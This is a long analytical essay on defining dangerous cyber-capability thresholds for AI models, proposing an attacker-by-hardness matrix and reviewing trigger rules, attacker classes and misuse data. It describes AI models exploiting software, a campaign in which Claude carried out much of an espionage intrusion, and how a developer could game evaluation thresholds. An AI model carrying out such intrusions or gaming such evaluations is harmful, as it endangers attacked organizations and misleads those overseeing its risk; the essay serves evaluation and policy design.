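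OpenAI's own tests have quickly become too easy for newer models. By September 2026, the company had therefore retired two that it used to assess High capability. ExploitBench may be next, now that a model has a perfect score on it.

A developer that relies on judgment can also act on incomplete evidence. OpenAI tightened security on August 7, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra was Critical. If the rule had required success against, for example, ten specified products, OpenAI could have waited until Astra had broken all ten. A developer could also use a published list to see exactly which products its model must fail to break to avoid the label.

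The argument against is that outsiders can't check the decision. OpenAI has published how long the attacks took and what Astra had to work with, but not which products Astra attacked or how they were configured. It has a good reason to withhold those details, since the flaws may still be open on many people's computers. But the classification depends on whether the targets were "hardened", and readers have to trust OpenAI about that.

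This matters less when a company classifies its own model as dangerous, because it has little to gain from exaggerating. OpenAI's decision led to delays and extra safeguards. But a company that wants to release a model quickly could get the same results from the same tests and decide that the targets weren't hardened enough to count, and nobody outside the company could show that it was wrong. Microsoft also uses the phrase "hardened targets", but there is no way to tell whether Astra's results would meet its threshold as well as OpenAI's.

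Both sides have a point, but the worry that a definition will become outdated applies mainly to fixed lists, and a definition doesn't have to be a fixed list. For a single product, "hardened" could mean the latest stable release on the day of the test, with all its default protections turned on. That definition would keep up with the defenses, and using it would have revealed the mistake in the browser test. The developer could give the configuration to an independent tester in confidence and publish it once the product's maker had fixed the flaws. Experts would still decide how many products are "many" and which ones are critical, but readers would know what defenses the model had faced.

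The same approach wouldn't work for a whole organization, because a bank, for example, has no stable release. A definition would have to describe levels of protection in general terms, but precisely enough for a tester to build an example of each.

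## Building an attacker-by-hardness matrix

If testers had several well-defined grades of protection, they could combine them with RAND's attacker classes in a table, with attackers down the side and targets across the top. Each cell of this attacker-by-hardness matrix would show how often that kind of attacker gets into that kind of target. Testers could fill in the matrix with and without an AI model to see how the model changes those rates.

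The matrix is an original proposal that combines rows from RAND with cells whose meaning has a precedent in risk analysis. The worked example uses invented numbers.

### Rows, columns and cells

The rows are RAND's five classes, with OC3 split into crime syndicates and insiders, plus a row for a model acting alone. Somebody still has to start that model and pay for its computing time but contributes no expertise.

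The model's row needs to state the budget of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) allowed in testing. Anterola and colleagues note that models' results on AISI's simulated corporate network improved by up to 59% when testers allowed 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of leveling off. A model that never completes an attack on one budget may therefore complete it on a larger one.

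The columns are grades of target hardness. Each table should cover only one kind of attack, because a company can be strong against one kind and weak against another. A table for attacks over the internet should grade network defenses, and a table for bribery should grade how a company screens and supervises its staff.

Each cell gives the chance that one operation succeeds with no more people, time and money than the attacker's class allows. The number of attacks and the size of the losses need separate estimates. Testers have to specify the goal, since taking over one laptop is much easier than taking over the whole network. Unlike RAND's feasibility scores, a cell counts only whole operations that succeed, not single steps toward the goal.

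The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard for analyzing security risks, already has a measure close to what this cell would hold. It defines vulnerability as the probability that an attacker's capability exceeds the target's resistance. An analyst can estimate this from the share of attacks that succeed, or by estimating capability and resistance separately and calculating how often capability is greater. For example, a password that resists 80% of all attackers would fall to about one in five attackers chosen at random, but to nearly all attackers from the most capable tenth, so it needs a different probability in each row.

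### Filling it in twice

Testers first fill in the matrix for attackers without AI, so they have to define "without AI". OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber thresholds state no baseline. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with every new model, but it gets harder to use each year because testers will struggle to find hackers who still work as they did in 2021.

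They then fill in the matrix again for the same attackers using the model. It's easy to change the attackers by accident. Anterola and colleagues give illustrative chances of success with and without a model as capable as Mythos Preview, for five tiers of attacker adapted from RAND's classes. With the model, the chance rises from 50% to 60% for ransomware attacks on large companies, but falls from 20% to 1% for zero-day attacks on hardened organizations. If the attackers were the same in both estimates, that fall would mean the model made elite hackers much worse.

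This is because the 1% applies only to the extra attempts AI causes, many of them by less skilled newcomers who fail. That is a sensible way to estimate total harm, but in a matrix those newcomers belong in a lower row. The estimates also pair each tier with its usual victims, so they fill only one or two cells per row. They don't show what the weakest attackers could do to a hardened organization, which is one of the main things a matrix should show.

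Most cells will probably have to come from expert judgment, at least at first. With five grades of hardness, there are 30 cells to fill without AI and 35 for each AI model, because each model adds a row of its own. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had nine cybersecurity experts make estimates of this kind, discuss their disagreements, and then estimate again.

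They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but it is still encouraging for a table of probabilities. But their estimates of uplift diverged more for AI that could do harder tasks, so the cells for the most capable models, which matter most to a threshold, would be the least certain.

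The estimates in the matrix can easily be checked for consistency. Each of RAND's classes of outside attacker has at least as much of every resource as the class below, so within a column the chance of success should never fall as the attacker class rises. If each grade of hardness includes all the defenses of the grade below, the chance of success should also never rise from left to right, as targets get harder. If an estimate breaks this pattern, either the estimate is wrong or someone has misclassified an attacker or a target.

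### Two models that look the same

Suppose the targets come in three grades, and two AI models, A and B, are available:

| Attacker | Soft target | Medium target | Hard target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Professional without AI | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Crime syndicate without AI | 85% | 60% | 20% |
| Novice with model A | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Novice with model B | 60% | 2% | 0.1% |

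Under a threshold based only on novices attacking soft targets, models A and B would count as equally dangerous, since both raise a novice's chance of success from 20% to 60%. The full table shows that model A also gives novices a 20% chance against medium targets, the same chance they had against soft targets without either model, while model B doesn't help them against anything harder than a soft target.

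Murray and colleagues distinguish "efficacy uplift", an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds, from "target uplift", a greater ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. Both models provide efficacy uplift against soft targets, but only model A provides target uplift.

Model B could still be a serious problem. If most of the world's computers are soft targets, tripling a novice's chances against them might do more damage than anything model A does to hard ones. The matrix separates the two kinds of help so that people can weigh them, but it doesn't show which is worse.

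Testers can't fill in one row of the matrix and infer the others from it. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack and found no consistent tendency for AI to help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. Their results came from estimates, so they don't prove that no such tendency exists, but anyone who assumes one needs evidence for it.

### Ratios and differences

It isn't obvious which of model A's effects is the largest:

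| Target | Without AI | With model A | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 20% | 60% | 3 times | 40 points |
| Medium | 2% | 20% | 10 times | 18 points |
| Hard | 0.1% | 2% | 20 times | 1.9 points |

The hard target is the worst case by ratio, but the soft target is the worst by difference. If novices made 1,000 attempts on each kind of target, model A would give them about 400 extra successes against soft targets, 180 against medium ones and 19 against hard ones. The difference is better for estimating how many more victims there will be, while the ratio better shows when something very rare has become much less rare.

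Both the ratio and the difference can mislead. A model that raised a novice's chance from one in a million to 20 in a million would also have a ratio of 20, though hardly anyone would notice the effect. For soft targets, the ratio can never exceed five, because novices already succeed 20% of the time. The difference has the opposite bias and will nearly always be small for hard targets, even if the model has made an important new kind of attack possible.

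Ratios are also difficult to measure for hard targets. If 100 novices without AI each attacked a hard target, there would be about a 90% chance that none succeeded. The testers would then have no baseline to divide by and couldn't tell a twentyfold increase from a hundredfold one.

Developers therefore have to choose a measure as well as a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends putting a figure on "material uplift", but "at least double" and "at least 20 points" are different thresholds. Anterola and colleagues sketch a ratio-based trigger for biological weapons that might apply once a model doubled the chance of a successful attack, but they think the evidence needed to use it doesn't yet exist. In the cyber example, both models would meet a doubling threshold, because each triples the novice's chance of success against soft targets.

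Developers could also require both a relative and an absolute increase. If a rule called for at least a fivefold increase and at least ten percentage points, only model A's effect on medium targets would meet it. Those thresholds are arbitrary, but combining them avoids both kinds of mistake by excluding hard targets, where the absolute change is tiny, and soft ones, where the ratio is more modest.

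### Four possible trigger rules

A filled-in matrix isn't yet a threshold. It needs a rule for when the developer must act. These are four candidates, assuming that soft targets have the defenses meant to stop novices:

| Rule | Does model A trigger it? | Does model B? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker class defeats the level built to stop it, succeeding more than half the time | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker gains one full class | Yes | No |
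| Any cell newly passes 10% | Yes | No |
| The model alone passes 10% against medium targets | Possibly | No |

The easiest rule to explain is one that applies when attackers defeat the level of defense built to stop them, which the defense's owner would want to know. But it covers only one grade of target for each attacker, so it can't distinguish the two models. It also doesn't count novices getting into medium targets ten times as often.

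A rule that triggers when a model raises an attacker by a full class does separate models A and B. A novice with model A does exactly as well as a professional without AI, whereas a novice with model B does so only against soft targets. The rule has to require a match in every column, or model B would trigger it too.

RAND's classes are unevenly spaced, so a model could help an OC2 attacker much more than an OC1 attacker without triggering the rule. Help to OC5 attackers can't trigger the rule either, because there is no higher class for them to reach.

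A rule with a fixed probability limit needs the word "newly" because crime syndicates get into soft targets 85% of the time without AI, so a rule based only on high probabilities would apply to every model. The choice of limit also affects which models the rule covers. At 10%, it applies only to model A, which raises the novice's chance against medium targets from 2% to 20%. At 50%, it applies to both models because of their effect on attacks against soft targets. Model A would trigger the rule at any limit from 0.1% to just under 60%, and model B only from 20% to just under 60%.

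The novice's results set only an upper limit on how well each model attacks on its own. A novice can leave all the work to the model, so a novice with the model should do at least as well as the model alone on the same budget. Model B alone therefore can't succeed more than 2% of the time against medium targets. Model A alone could succeed up to 20% of the time, or hardly ever if it is mainly good at advising people. If it hardly ever succeeds alone, a rule based only on what the model does alone would not classify it as dangerous, even though it makes novices far more dangerous.

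### How much success is "non-zero"?

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule of this last kind. A model would need extra safeguards once it completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack at a rate above zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. They prefer this to a limit such as 5% because a company could dispute the choice of 5%. No model had completed the whole attack before 2026, so the first completions marked a real change.

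To avoid relying on one lucky run, the proposed rule would apply only if the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that reasonably fit the results, is above zero. But with the specified method, Clopper–Pearson, a single success puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts there were. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one completion", and the interval gives no protection against luck.

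The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 2% has about an 18% chance of completing the attack at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100, so a developer that runs fewer tests is less likely to trigger the rule. Choosing the number of attempts in effect sets a success-rate threshold, and that choice is as open to dispute as a 5% threshold would be.

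GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts in 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The result would trigger their non-zero rule, but it doesn't show with confidence that the rate is above 5%, which would take at least three completions in ten attempts. The rule is therefore more cautious than one that requires such confidence. Anterola and colleagues may want that, but a stated limit would make it clearer how cautious the rule is.

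A rule about cells newly passing a stated limit is probably the best of the four. It can cover every attacker, including a model acting alone, whose row starts out empty. Its main drawback is that it requires estimating many cells instead of one, though the expected pattern reduces the work. For example, if novices with a model pass the limit against hard targets, evaluators don't need to test them against medium ones.

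### The circularity objection

All of this assumes that the columns mean something independent of the rows. If they were RAND's security levels, the matrix would be circular, as it would be with the industrial levels:

1. A network is at SL3 only if it is likely to stop OC3 attackers.
2. If OC3 attackers usually get into a network, it isn't at SL3.
3. So OC3 attackers never usually get into SL3 networks, whatever any test finds. The same is true of every other level and its matching class.
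4. Weaker attackers can't do better, because each class includes the abilities of the classes below it.
5. The matrix without AI therefore shows what the labels mean and provides no evidence about real networks.

This settles the general pattern in 15 of the 25 cells in a table of RAND's five classes and five levels. It also settles the other ten, where the attacker's class is higher than the target's level, if a network's level means the highest one it reaches. For example, a network that was likely to stop OC4 attackers would be at SL4, so OC4 attackers must have reasonable prospects against any network labeled SL3.

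Adding AI makes the problem worse. Suppose an OC3 team with a new model starts getting into SL3 networks. Someone could reclassify the networks as no longer SL3, or the team as OC4. Either change restores the original pattern, so the rule about attackers defeating the level built to stop them never applies.

A partial answer is to put a date on the definition. SL3 could mean a network that would likely have stopped OC3 attackers working without AI in 2024. The pattern without AI would still be true by definition, but the definition would no longer determine the results with AI. This solves the logical problem, but testers would still have to find or build an SL3 network, and they could confirm its level only by having OC3 teams attack it many times.

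RAND's feasibility scores don't provide the missing evidence either, since they would fill only the SL1 column, and only for single attack vectors.

The Open Group's standard has a similar problem. It measures a defense by the percentage of attackers it can resist, and The Open Group admits that security has no scale as well defined as the one for rope strength. Unlike a rope's rating of 500 pounds per square inch, which stays the same whatever the load, a defense's rating of 80% falls when attackers improve. The standard also ranks attackers by percentile, so if AI helped all of them equally, the average attacker would still be at the 50th percentile and the scale would not show the improvement.

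### Grading targets independently

The simplest repair is to define each column by a list of defenses. RAND's lists of controls could serve as a first draft for SL1 to SL5. A tester could then build a network with everything on the SL3 list and see who gets in. If OC3 attackers usually succeed, the list was inadequate, but the column can keep its SL3 label. A list of controls doesn't guarantee security, but that matters less here because the matrix is meant to measure how much security the list provides. The list needs a version number so that two tests a year apart use the same network.

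A list describes a column but doesn't show how far apart the columns are. The SL3 network might be slightly harder to break into than the SL2 network, or a hundred times harder. Testers could measure the difference in effort, as in Common Criteria, by recording how much time and skill people without AI need to get into each network.

Testers could also estimate hardness from a record of who succeeded at what. The standard method is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes it as giving each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β, on the same scale. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

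chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

In the matrix, attackers would be the test-takers and networks the problems. An attacker whose ability equals a network's difficulty would have a 50% chance of success. That chance would be about 73% if the attacker's ability were one point higher than the difficulty, and about 27% if it were one point lower.

*CWE-bench* (2026) uses this model to compare 11 AI agents on 250 security tasks. Each agent tried each task four times. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77% for the strongest group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the weakest. It also predicts that the strongest agent would succeed less than half the time on each of 66 tasks. The benchmark mainly tests defensive work, so it doesn't measure how hard targets are to attack, but the same method would work for attacks.

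This is much less circular than defining SL3 by the attackers it stops. The difficulties come from the agents' successes and failures, but the model uses 261 estimated numbers to fit results from 2,750 pairs of agents and tasks. If an agent did well on hard tasks and badly on easy ones, the model's poor fit would be easy to see. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits the same kind of model to AI agents. Given one success and one failure at random, its model assigns the higher predicted chance of success to the actual success about 94% of the time.

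The same paper warns that estimated difficulty can also reflect factors such as how strict the grading is or how familiar the task is. For example, a simulated network's difficulty rating might be a poor measure of its defenses if the network appeared hard because testers stopped every attack after an hour, or easy because its flaws were in a model's training data.

Testers should estimate each network's hardness from the results of people working without AI, and then keep that estimate fixed, so that AI's help doesn't affect the column labels. If they combined a novice's results with and without model A, the networks would look easier than they are, and the measured uplift would be too small.

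The Rasch model is also a poor substitute for the matrix. It assumes that AI help raises general ability, multiplying the odds of success by the same factor against every target. In the worked example, models A and B both raise a novice's success rate against soft targets from 20% to 60%, a sixfold increase in the odds. The Rasch model would then predict success rates of about 11% against medium targets and 0.6% against hard ones. Those predictions are too low for model A, which gives 20% and 2%, and too high for model B, which gives 2% and 0.1%. Testers can use the Rasch model to place the columns, but they still have to examine the cells.

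### Targets that nobody can break

If nobody ever gets into a network, it might be slightly too hard for the people who tried or close to impregnable. No statistical analysis of the results can distinguish these cases, so someone has to judge the network's difficulty in another way.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for scoring the difficulty of simulated attacks. Before any model attempts a scenario, the scenario's designers divide the attack into steps and score each step on five skills, such as finding flaws, gathering information and staying hidden. They separately score the planning needed for the whole attack. A total below 4 means a newcomer to security research could usually carry out the attack, while 4 to 6.9 calls for an experienced researcher, 7 to 8.9 for an expert, and 9 or more for top-level skill.

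Each additional point multiplies difficulty by a roughly constant factor, so the hardest parts of an attack largely determine its score. Two skills that each score 3.0 in the same step combine to 3.7, not 6. But many easy steps still raise the score. Irregular scored a ten-step imitation of operations by APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4, which is within a newcomer's reach, while the whole operation scored 5.4.

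These scores don't depend on which attackers later succeed, so they avoid the circularity. They also let Irregular estimate uplift directly. If a model completes a step that normally takes an expert, it gives its user expert-level ability. That is a large gain for a novice and little or none for an expert. The estimate probably overstates the gain for novices in longer attacks, where they may not know which step to ask for next.

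The scoring is subjective, as Irregular acknowledges, though written descriptions for each score and a second reviewer should limit disagreement. It also measures the difficulty of the whole attack, which depends on more than the target's defenses. For example, an attack may need more planning simply because the network is large. The system leaves out physical steps such as entering a building, so it could help grade the columns of a matrix for attacks over the internet, but not for every operation an OC4 attacker might run.

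## Whether scales made for weight theft fit other AI-enabled attacks

RAND built its scale to judge who could steal an AI company's weights. A threshold for dangerous cyber capability has to cover hospitals, banks, power companies and any other target, and many attackers want to disrupt systems rather than copy what's on them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

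### Stealing a secret and stopping a service

RAND considered only theft, and the draft SL5 standard covers sabotage, but only of AI systems. Anterola and colleagues have adapted RAND's classes into tiers for attacks on other victims.

Most of RAND's nine categories of attack vector still apply when the aim is to disrupt. The last two columns of this table are judgments, not measurements:

| Category | If the aim is to disrupt | What AI adds |
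|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Carries over | A lot, in finding flaws and writing exploits |
| Compromising credentials | Carries over | A lot, especially in writing convincing messages to staff |
| Undermining the access control system | Carries over | A lot in finding flaws, little in planting a backdoor in somebody else's product |
| Bypassing the main defenses | Mostly carries over, though a spare copy of secret data is no use to a saboteur | Some, in searching many systems for mistakes |
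| AI-specific attacks | Matter only if the victim runs AI | Some |
| Isolated networks, wiretaps and stray signals | Reaching an isolated network still matters, but listening helps only with planning | Little, since most of it needs equipment or access near the target |
| Physical access | Carries over, and the intruder doesn't have to leave with any data | Almost nothing |
| Supply chain | Carries over, and one tampered product can reach many victims | Some for software, little for hardware |
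| Human intelligence | Carries over, since an insider can switch things off | Little beyond research and drafting |

RAND's list of attack vectors leaves out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, because they don't bring the attacker closer to any secret. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, includes them among seven typical kinds of attack, along with phishing and destructive malware.

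The defenses carry over less well than the attacks. RAND's SL4 limit on outgoing data could stretch the theft of a terabyte to years, but a command to shut down a pump is tiny and incoming. Backups, which RAND lists among the basic measures at SL1, can't recover a stolen secret, but they may determine whether ransomware disrupts a hospital for a day or a month. The FortiGate attacker targeted victims' backup servers, possibly as a first step toward ransomware, according to AWS. At SL5, a company puts secrecy ahead of keeping its service running, which a hospital can't do.

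A network could therefore be at SL4 against thieves and barely at SL2 against saboteurs. A matrix for disruptive attacks needs its own lists of controls, and the industrial standard might be a better starting point than RAND's levels because it already scores availability separately. Testers would also have to specify how long a service must be down for an attack to count, since an outage can last ten minutes or ten weeks, whereas the loss from a theft is complete once the thief has a copy.

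RAND's scores would also need revision because they depend partly on how much cost and risk an attacker would accept to steal a leading AI model. Crime syndicates get a 4 for bribery on that basis. Few gangs would spend months preparing to bribe a receptionist at a dental practice, so the scores for expensive methods are probably too high for ordinary victims. They could be too low for sabotage in wartime, when a state might take risks it wouldn't take for a theft.

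### An attacker who fits no class

AI helps mainly with a few of the attack categories. A model can search software for flaws for hours on end, but it can't enter a data center, pay a bribe or tap a country's phone network. AI might next become useful for placing an insider, since a remote employee may never have to turn up in person.

Weak attackers could already target the software supply chain. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks such as poisoning open-source components highly feasible for every class of attacker. They rated tampering with hardware much harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access or contacts in manufacturing. AI can probably widen this gap between software and hardware attacks.

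Imagine a model that gives an amateur the same scores as OC4 for exploiting software and deceiving people, but changes nothing else. The first three columns of scores are RAND's, and the last is invented:

| Attack vector | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | Amateur with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having many zero-days on hand | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Social engineering | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
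| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

This amateur is better than a crime syndicate at finding zero-days and worse at bribery. RAND's classes are cumulative, so an attacker must be able to do everything on the OC3 list to qualify for it. The amateur would end up in OC2, one class higher than before, despite having as many zero-days as an intelligence service.

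It made sense to grade a company's defenses by their weakest category, because that is where a thief will get in. But attackers need only one method that works, so their best category matters more than their worst, as long as the target is exposed to it. Limiting each matrix to one kind of attack solves most of the problem. The amateur's row would look like OC4's in a matrix of attacks over the internet and like OC1's in a matrix of attacks that use bribery.

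The FortiGate attacker shows a different mismatch, between output and skill. AWS found so many custom tools, in several programming languages, that it would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. One person or a very small group had produced them all with AI, but couldn't fix a failed exploit or adapt when the plan didn't work. In RAND's terms, the attacker had something like the output of an OC3 team and the skill of OC1 or OC2.

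The pattern also changes over time. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and attribution, but only about 6% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. Anyone filling in the table above from those results would have put exploitation among the areas where AI helped least. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score at exploiting known browser flaws. The tests differ in many ways, but the change is far too large for those differences to explain.

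### What separated the high-risk accounts

Records of real misuse give some idea of whether a scale based largely on skill picks out the right attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's activity on Claude, Anthropic's model, to methods in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score out of 100.

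The score gives up to 35 points for the threat the user poses, including intent and technical skill, up to 35 for how far the model could enable the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential impact. To see how much skill mattered, Guru and colleagues removed it from the score and correlated it with the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of methods a user tried was an equally poor predictor.

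The best single marker was using AI for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others inside a network. Of the 832 users, 54 (6.5%) did this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Most users wanted help with preparation instead, and 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware.

Guru and colleagues conclude that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how well they set up AI agents to carry out successive stages of an attack. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The campaign broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and got the maximum score of 100. Yet it used 30 methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than some low-risk ones. The human operators chose the goals and directed the final removal of data,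 while Claude did much of the work in between and decided what to try next.

The case is striking, but it is one case, and the statistics show only that users who used AI inside live networks got higher scores. Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives this sort of activity the highest risk weight, which may explain part of the connection. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, so it could mistake an expert who asks simple questions for a beginner. Such errors would make skill seem less important than it is.

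The score also doesn't measure whether attacks succeed. Its parts are added rather than multiplied, so a user with no evident bad intent who stumbled on a dangerous self-spreading program could still get a high score. Guru and colleagues chose addition to avoid missing worrying cases. They state that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will work, but a matrix needs that prediction. The low correlation therefore shows only that Anthropic's investigators had similar reasons to worry about skilled and unskilled users, not that the two groups broke into equal numbers of networks.

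The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also saw more users of low and moderate skill asking for help with live operations, which suggests that better detection doesn't explain all of it.

RAND's classes don't cover orchestration, where one operator directs many AI agents. The closest thing they count is people, but such an operator has something like a staff, so counting only the humans would underrate the operation. The rows of a matrix can still describe what the humans contribute, as long as testers also state what software surrounds the model. A novice typing into a chat window and a novice with a ready-made system for running attacks should get separate rows.

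Attackers like that second novice now exist. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that criminals have begun using agent frameworks designed for friendly testers, together with cheap open models. Skill already seems to have stopped distinguishing the most dangerous attackers, and orchestration will too if anyone can download it.

### Safe because nobody skilled has come

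Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organizations have avoided expert attacks because few people can carry them out, a condition it calls attacker scarcity. A software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert break-in, even if its defenses are poor, because the people capable of one have more valuable targets. Large companies also benefit, because their defenders can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

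AI could remove this protection without making any single attack more likely to succeed. Suppose a skilled crew needs 100 hours for each operation, 80 of them spent finding and exploiting flaws, and has time for 20 operations a year. If 60% succeed, it has 12 victims a year. If a model cuts the 80 hours to five, the crew can carry out four times as many operations and, at the same success rate, has 48 victims. The cell for that crew against that kind of target would show 60% in both cases.

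The example also shows why Irregular criticizes tests that give credit only to models that complete whole attacks. This model does one part of the job and still quadruples the number of victims. If it had eliminated the other 20 hours instead, the crew could have carried out only a quarter more operations.

Rodriguez and colleagues make a similar distinction between capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. A matrix of success rates records capability uplift but misses much of throughput uplift. For example, RAND assumes that a top state can run a hundred or more OC4 operations a year. If AI raised that number to 10,000, companies that no intelligence service would bother with today might become worth attacking, even if their defenses and the attackers' success rates stayed the same.

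One reply is that the matrix can stay as it is if analysts separately record how many attackers of each class there are, how many operations each can run in a year and which targets they choose. On this view, the matrix shouldn't be rejected for leaving out things it wasn't designed to measure.

That reply is sound within limits, and recent British evidence suggests the count is useful. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In late November, Martin reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness.

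Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts saw many more vulnerabilities coming to light but no matching rise in exploitation. The two reports may be measuring different things. AI-assisted attacks can become more common while the total number of attacks stays level, if the same criminals have changed their tools. Only a rise in the total would show that attackers had become less scarce.

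Counting separately has a weakness, because the number of attacks can affect how many succeed. Irregular expects defenders' first failures to come from the volume of alerts. If a company's analysts can investigate 100 alerts a day and receive 100, they look at every one. If they receive 1,000 and choose at random, they have only a 10% chance of investigating a real attack that day. The company is then an easier target, even though its controls haven't changed. A hardness grade for a monitored network should therefore state how many other alerts the staff are handling during the test.

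Irregular's argument also needs better evidence. Its main example is a difficult cryptography task that until recently separated human experts from AI models. This shows that expertise is becoming easier to get, but not how many firms have been safe because experts were scarce. If scarcity was protecting them, small firms should start to suffer the kinds of break-in that used to happen only to large ones. Insurers and incident responders could check for that.

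### A scale with a date on it

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. Anyone who uses them in a threshold has to decide whether to keep that reference point or update it, and the choice can determine whether the threshold is ever crossed. In this invented example, a developer must act when a model at least triples a novice's chance of success against a medium target:

| Year | Novice's chance of success | Compared with year 0 | Compared with the year before |
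|---|---|---|---|
| 0, without AI | 2% | – | – |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 12% | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5 times | 2.1 times |

On the fixed scale, the developer has to act in year 2. If somebody re-rates novices every year to include the AI they already have, the developer never has to act, even though novices have become more than 12 times as successful. Jackson and colleagues found this problem in frameworks that compare each model with the one before.

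A fixed scale has its own drawbacks. Every model after year 2 also crosses the line, so the threshold stops distinguishing between them unless it has further steps, such as 25% and 50%. The targets also become outdated. Martin reports that the head of the NCSC said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. A test network frozen in 2024 would lack those fixes, so a model could look alarming for breaking into software that careful organizations no longer run.

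Even 2024 isn't quite a no-AI baseline. RAND asked its experts what was feasible at the time, so their estimates include whatever help attackers were getting from chatbots. By early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues had more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to analyze. The help was probably modest, but to exclude it, experts would have to estimate what each class of attacker could have done without AI.

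Re-rating is more useful to defenders because a company choosing its security in 2026 needs to know which controls stop criminals now, not which ones would have stopped them two years ago.

Economists face a similar choice when they measure inflation, because what people buy changes along with prices. Rodriguez and colleagues propose an evolving "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks that analysts update as criminals change their habits. Testers would estimate how much AI reduces the time, effort and expertise needed for each stage of each attack.

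The basket can be updated without losing the comparison with earlier years. If the cost of a typical attack falls by 30% a year, it is at 70% of its original level after one year and 49% after two. Suppose a developer had promised to act when costs halved. On a scale re-rated each year, it would see two separate falls of 30%, neither large enough to trigger the promise. Linking the years together would show that costs had halved by the end of the second year.

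Versions of a matrix could be linked in the same way. When testers replace a 2024 network with a 2026 version, they could have the same attackers try both. If those attackers succeed 20% of the time against the old network and 10% against the new one, the difference comes from the defenses, and testers can separate it from later changes in how much AI helps attackers.

The attacks would still need to be chosen carefully. Rodriguez and colleagues picked theirs partly because AI seemed likely to help with them. That is sensible for finding danger early, but an index built from such attacks will exaggerate how much easier AI has made cyberattacks overall.

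## Weighing the cells by expected harm

A matrix of success rates doesn't show how much damage a model would do, even if every figure in it is right. A rise from 2% to 20% matters a great deal if thousands of attackers will attempt that kind of break-in, but hardly at all if nobody will. It also matters whether a success costs the victim $10,000 or $10 billion. To compare the cells, somebody has to estimate the number of attempts and the loss per success for each one, then multiply both by the chance of success. Adding up the results for all pairs of attacker and target gives the total expected harm.

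The harm AI adds is this total with the model minus the total without it. A model can increase any of the three quantities, but the matrix records only the chance of success.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues estimated all three quantities for nine kinds of attack, in a study led by the research organization SaferAI. They split the attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year. Each scenario pairs one of RAND's attacker classes with a type of victim:

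| Attacker | Victim | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Smaller firms and regional banks | Deceptive emails that redirect a payment |
| OC2 | Smaller organizations with valuable data | Data theft with purchased passwords, then extortion |
| OC2 | Smaller firms | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Denial of service |
| OC3 | Smaller firms | Ransomware |
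| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4 | A regional electric utility | Disruption |
| OC4 | A major multi-state electric utility | Disruption |
| OC5 | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Espionage |

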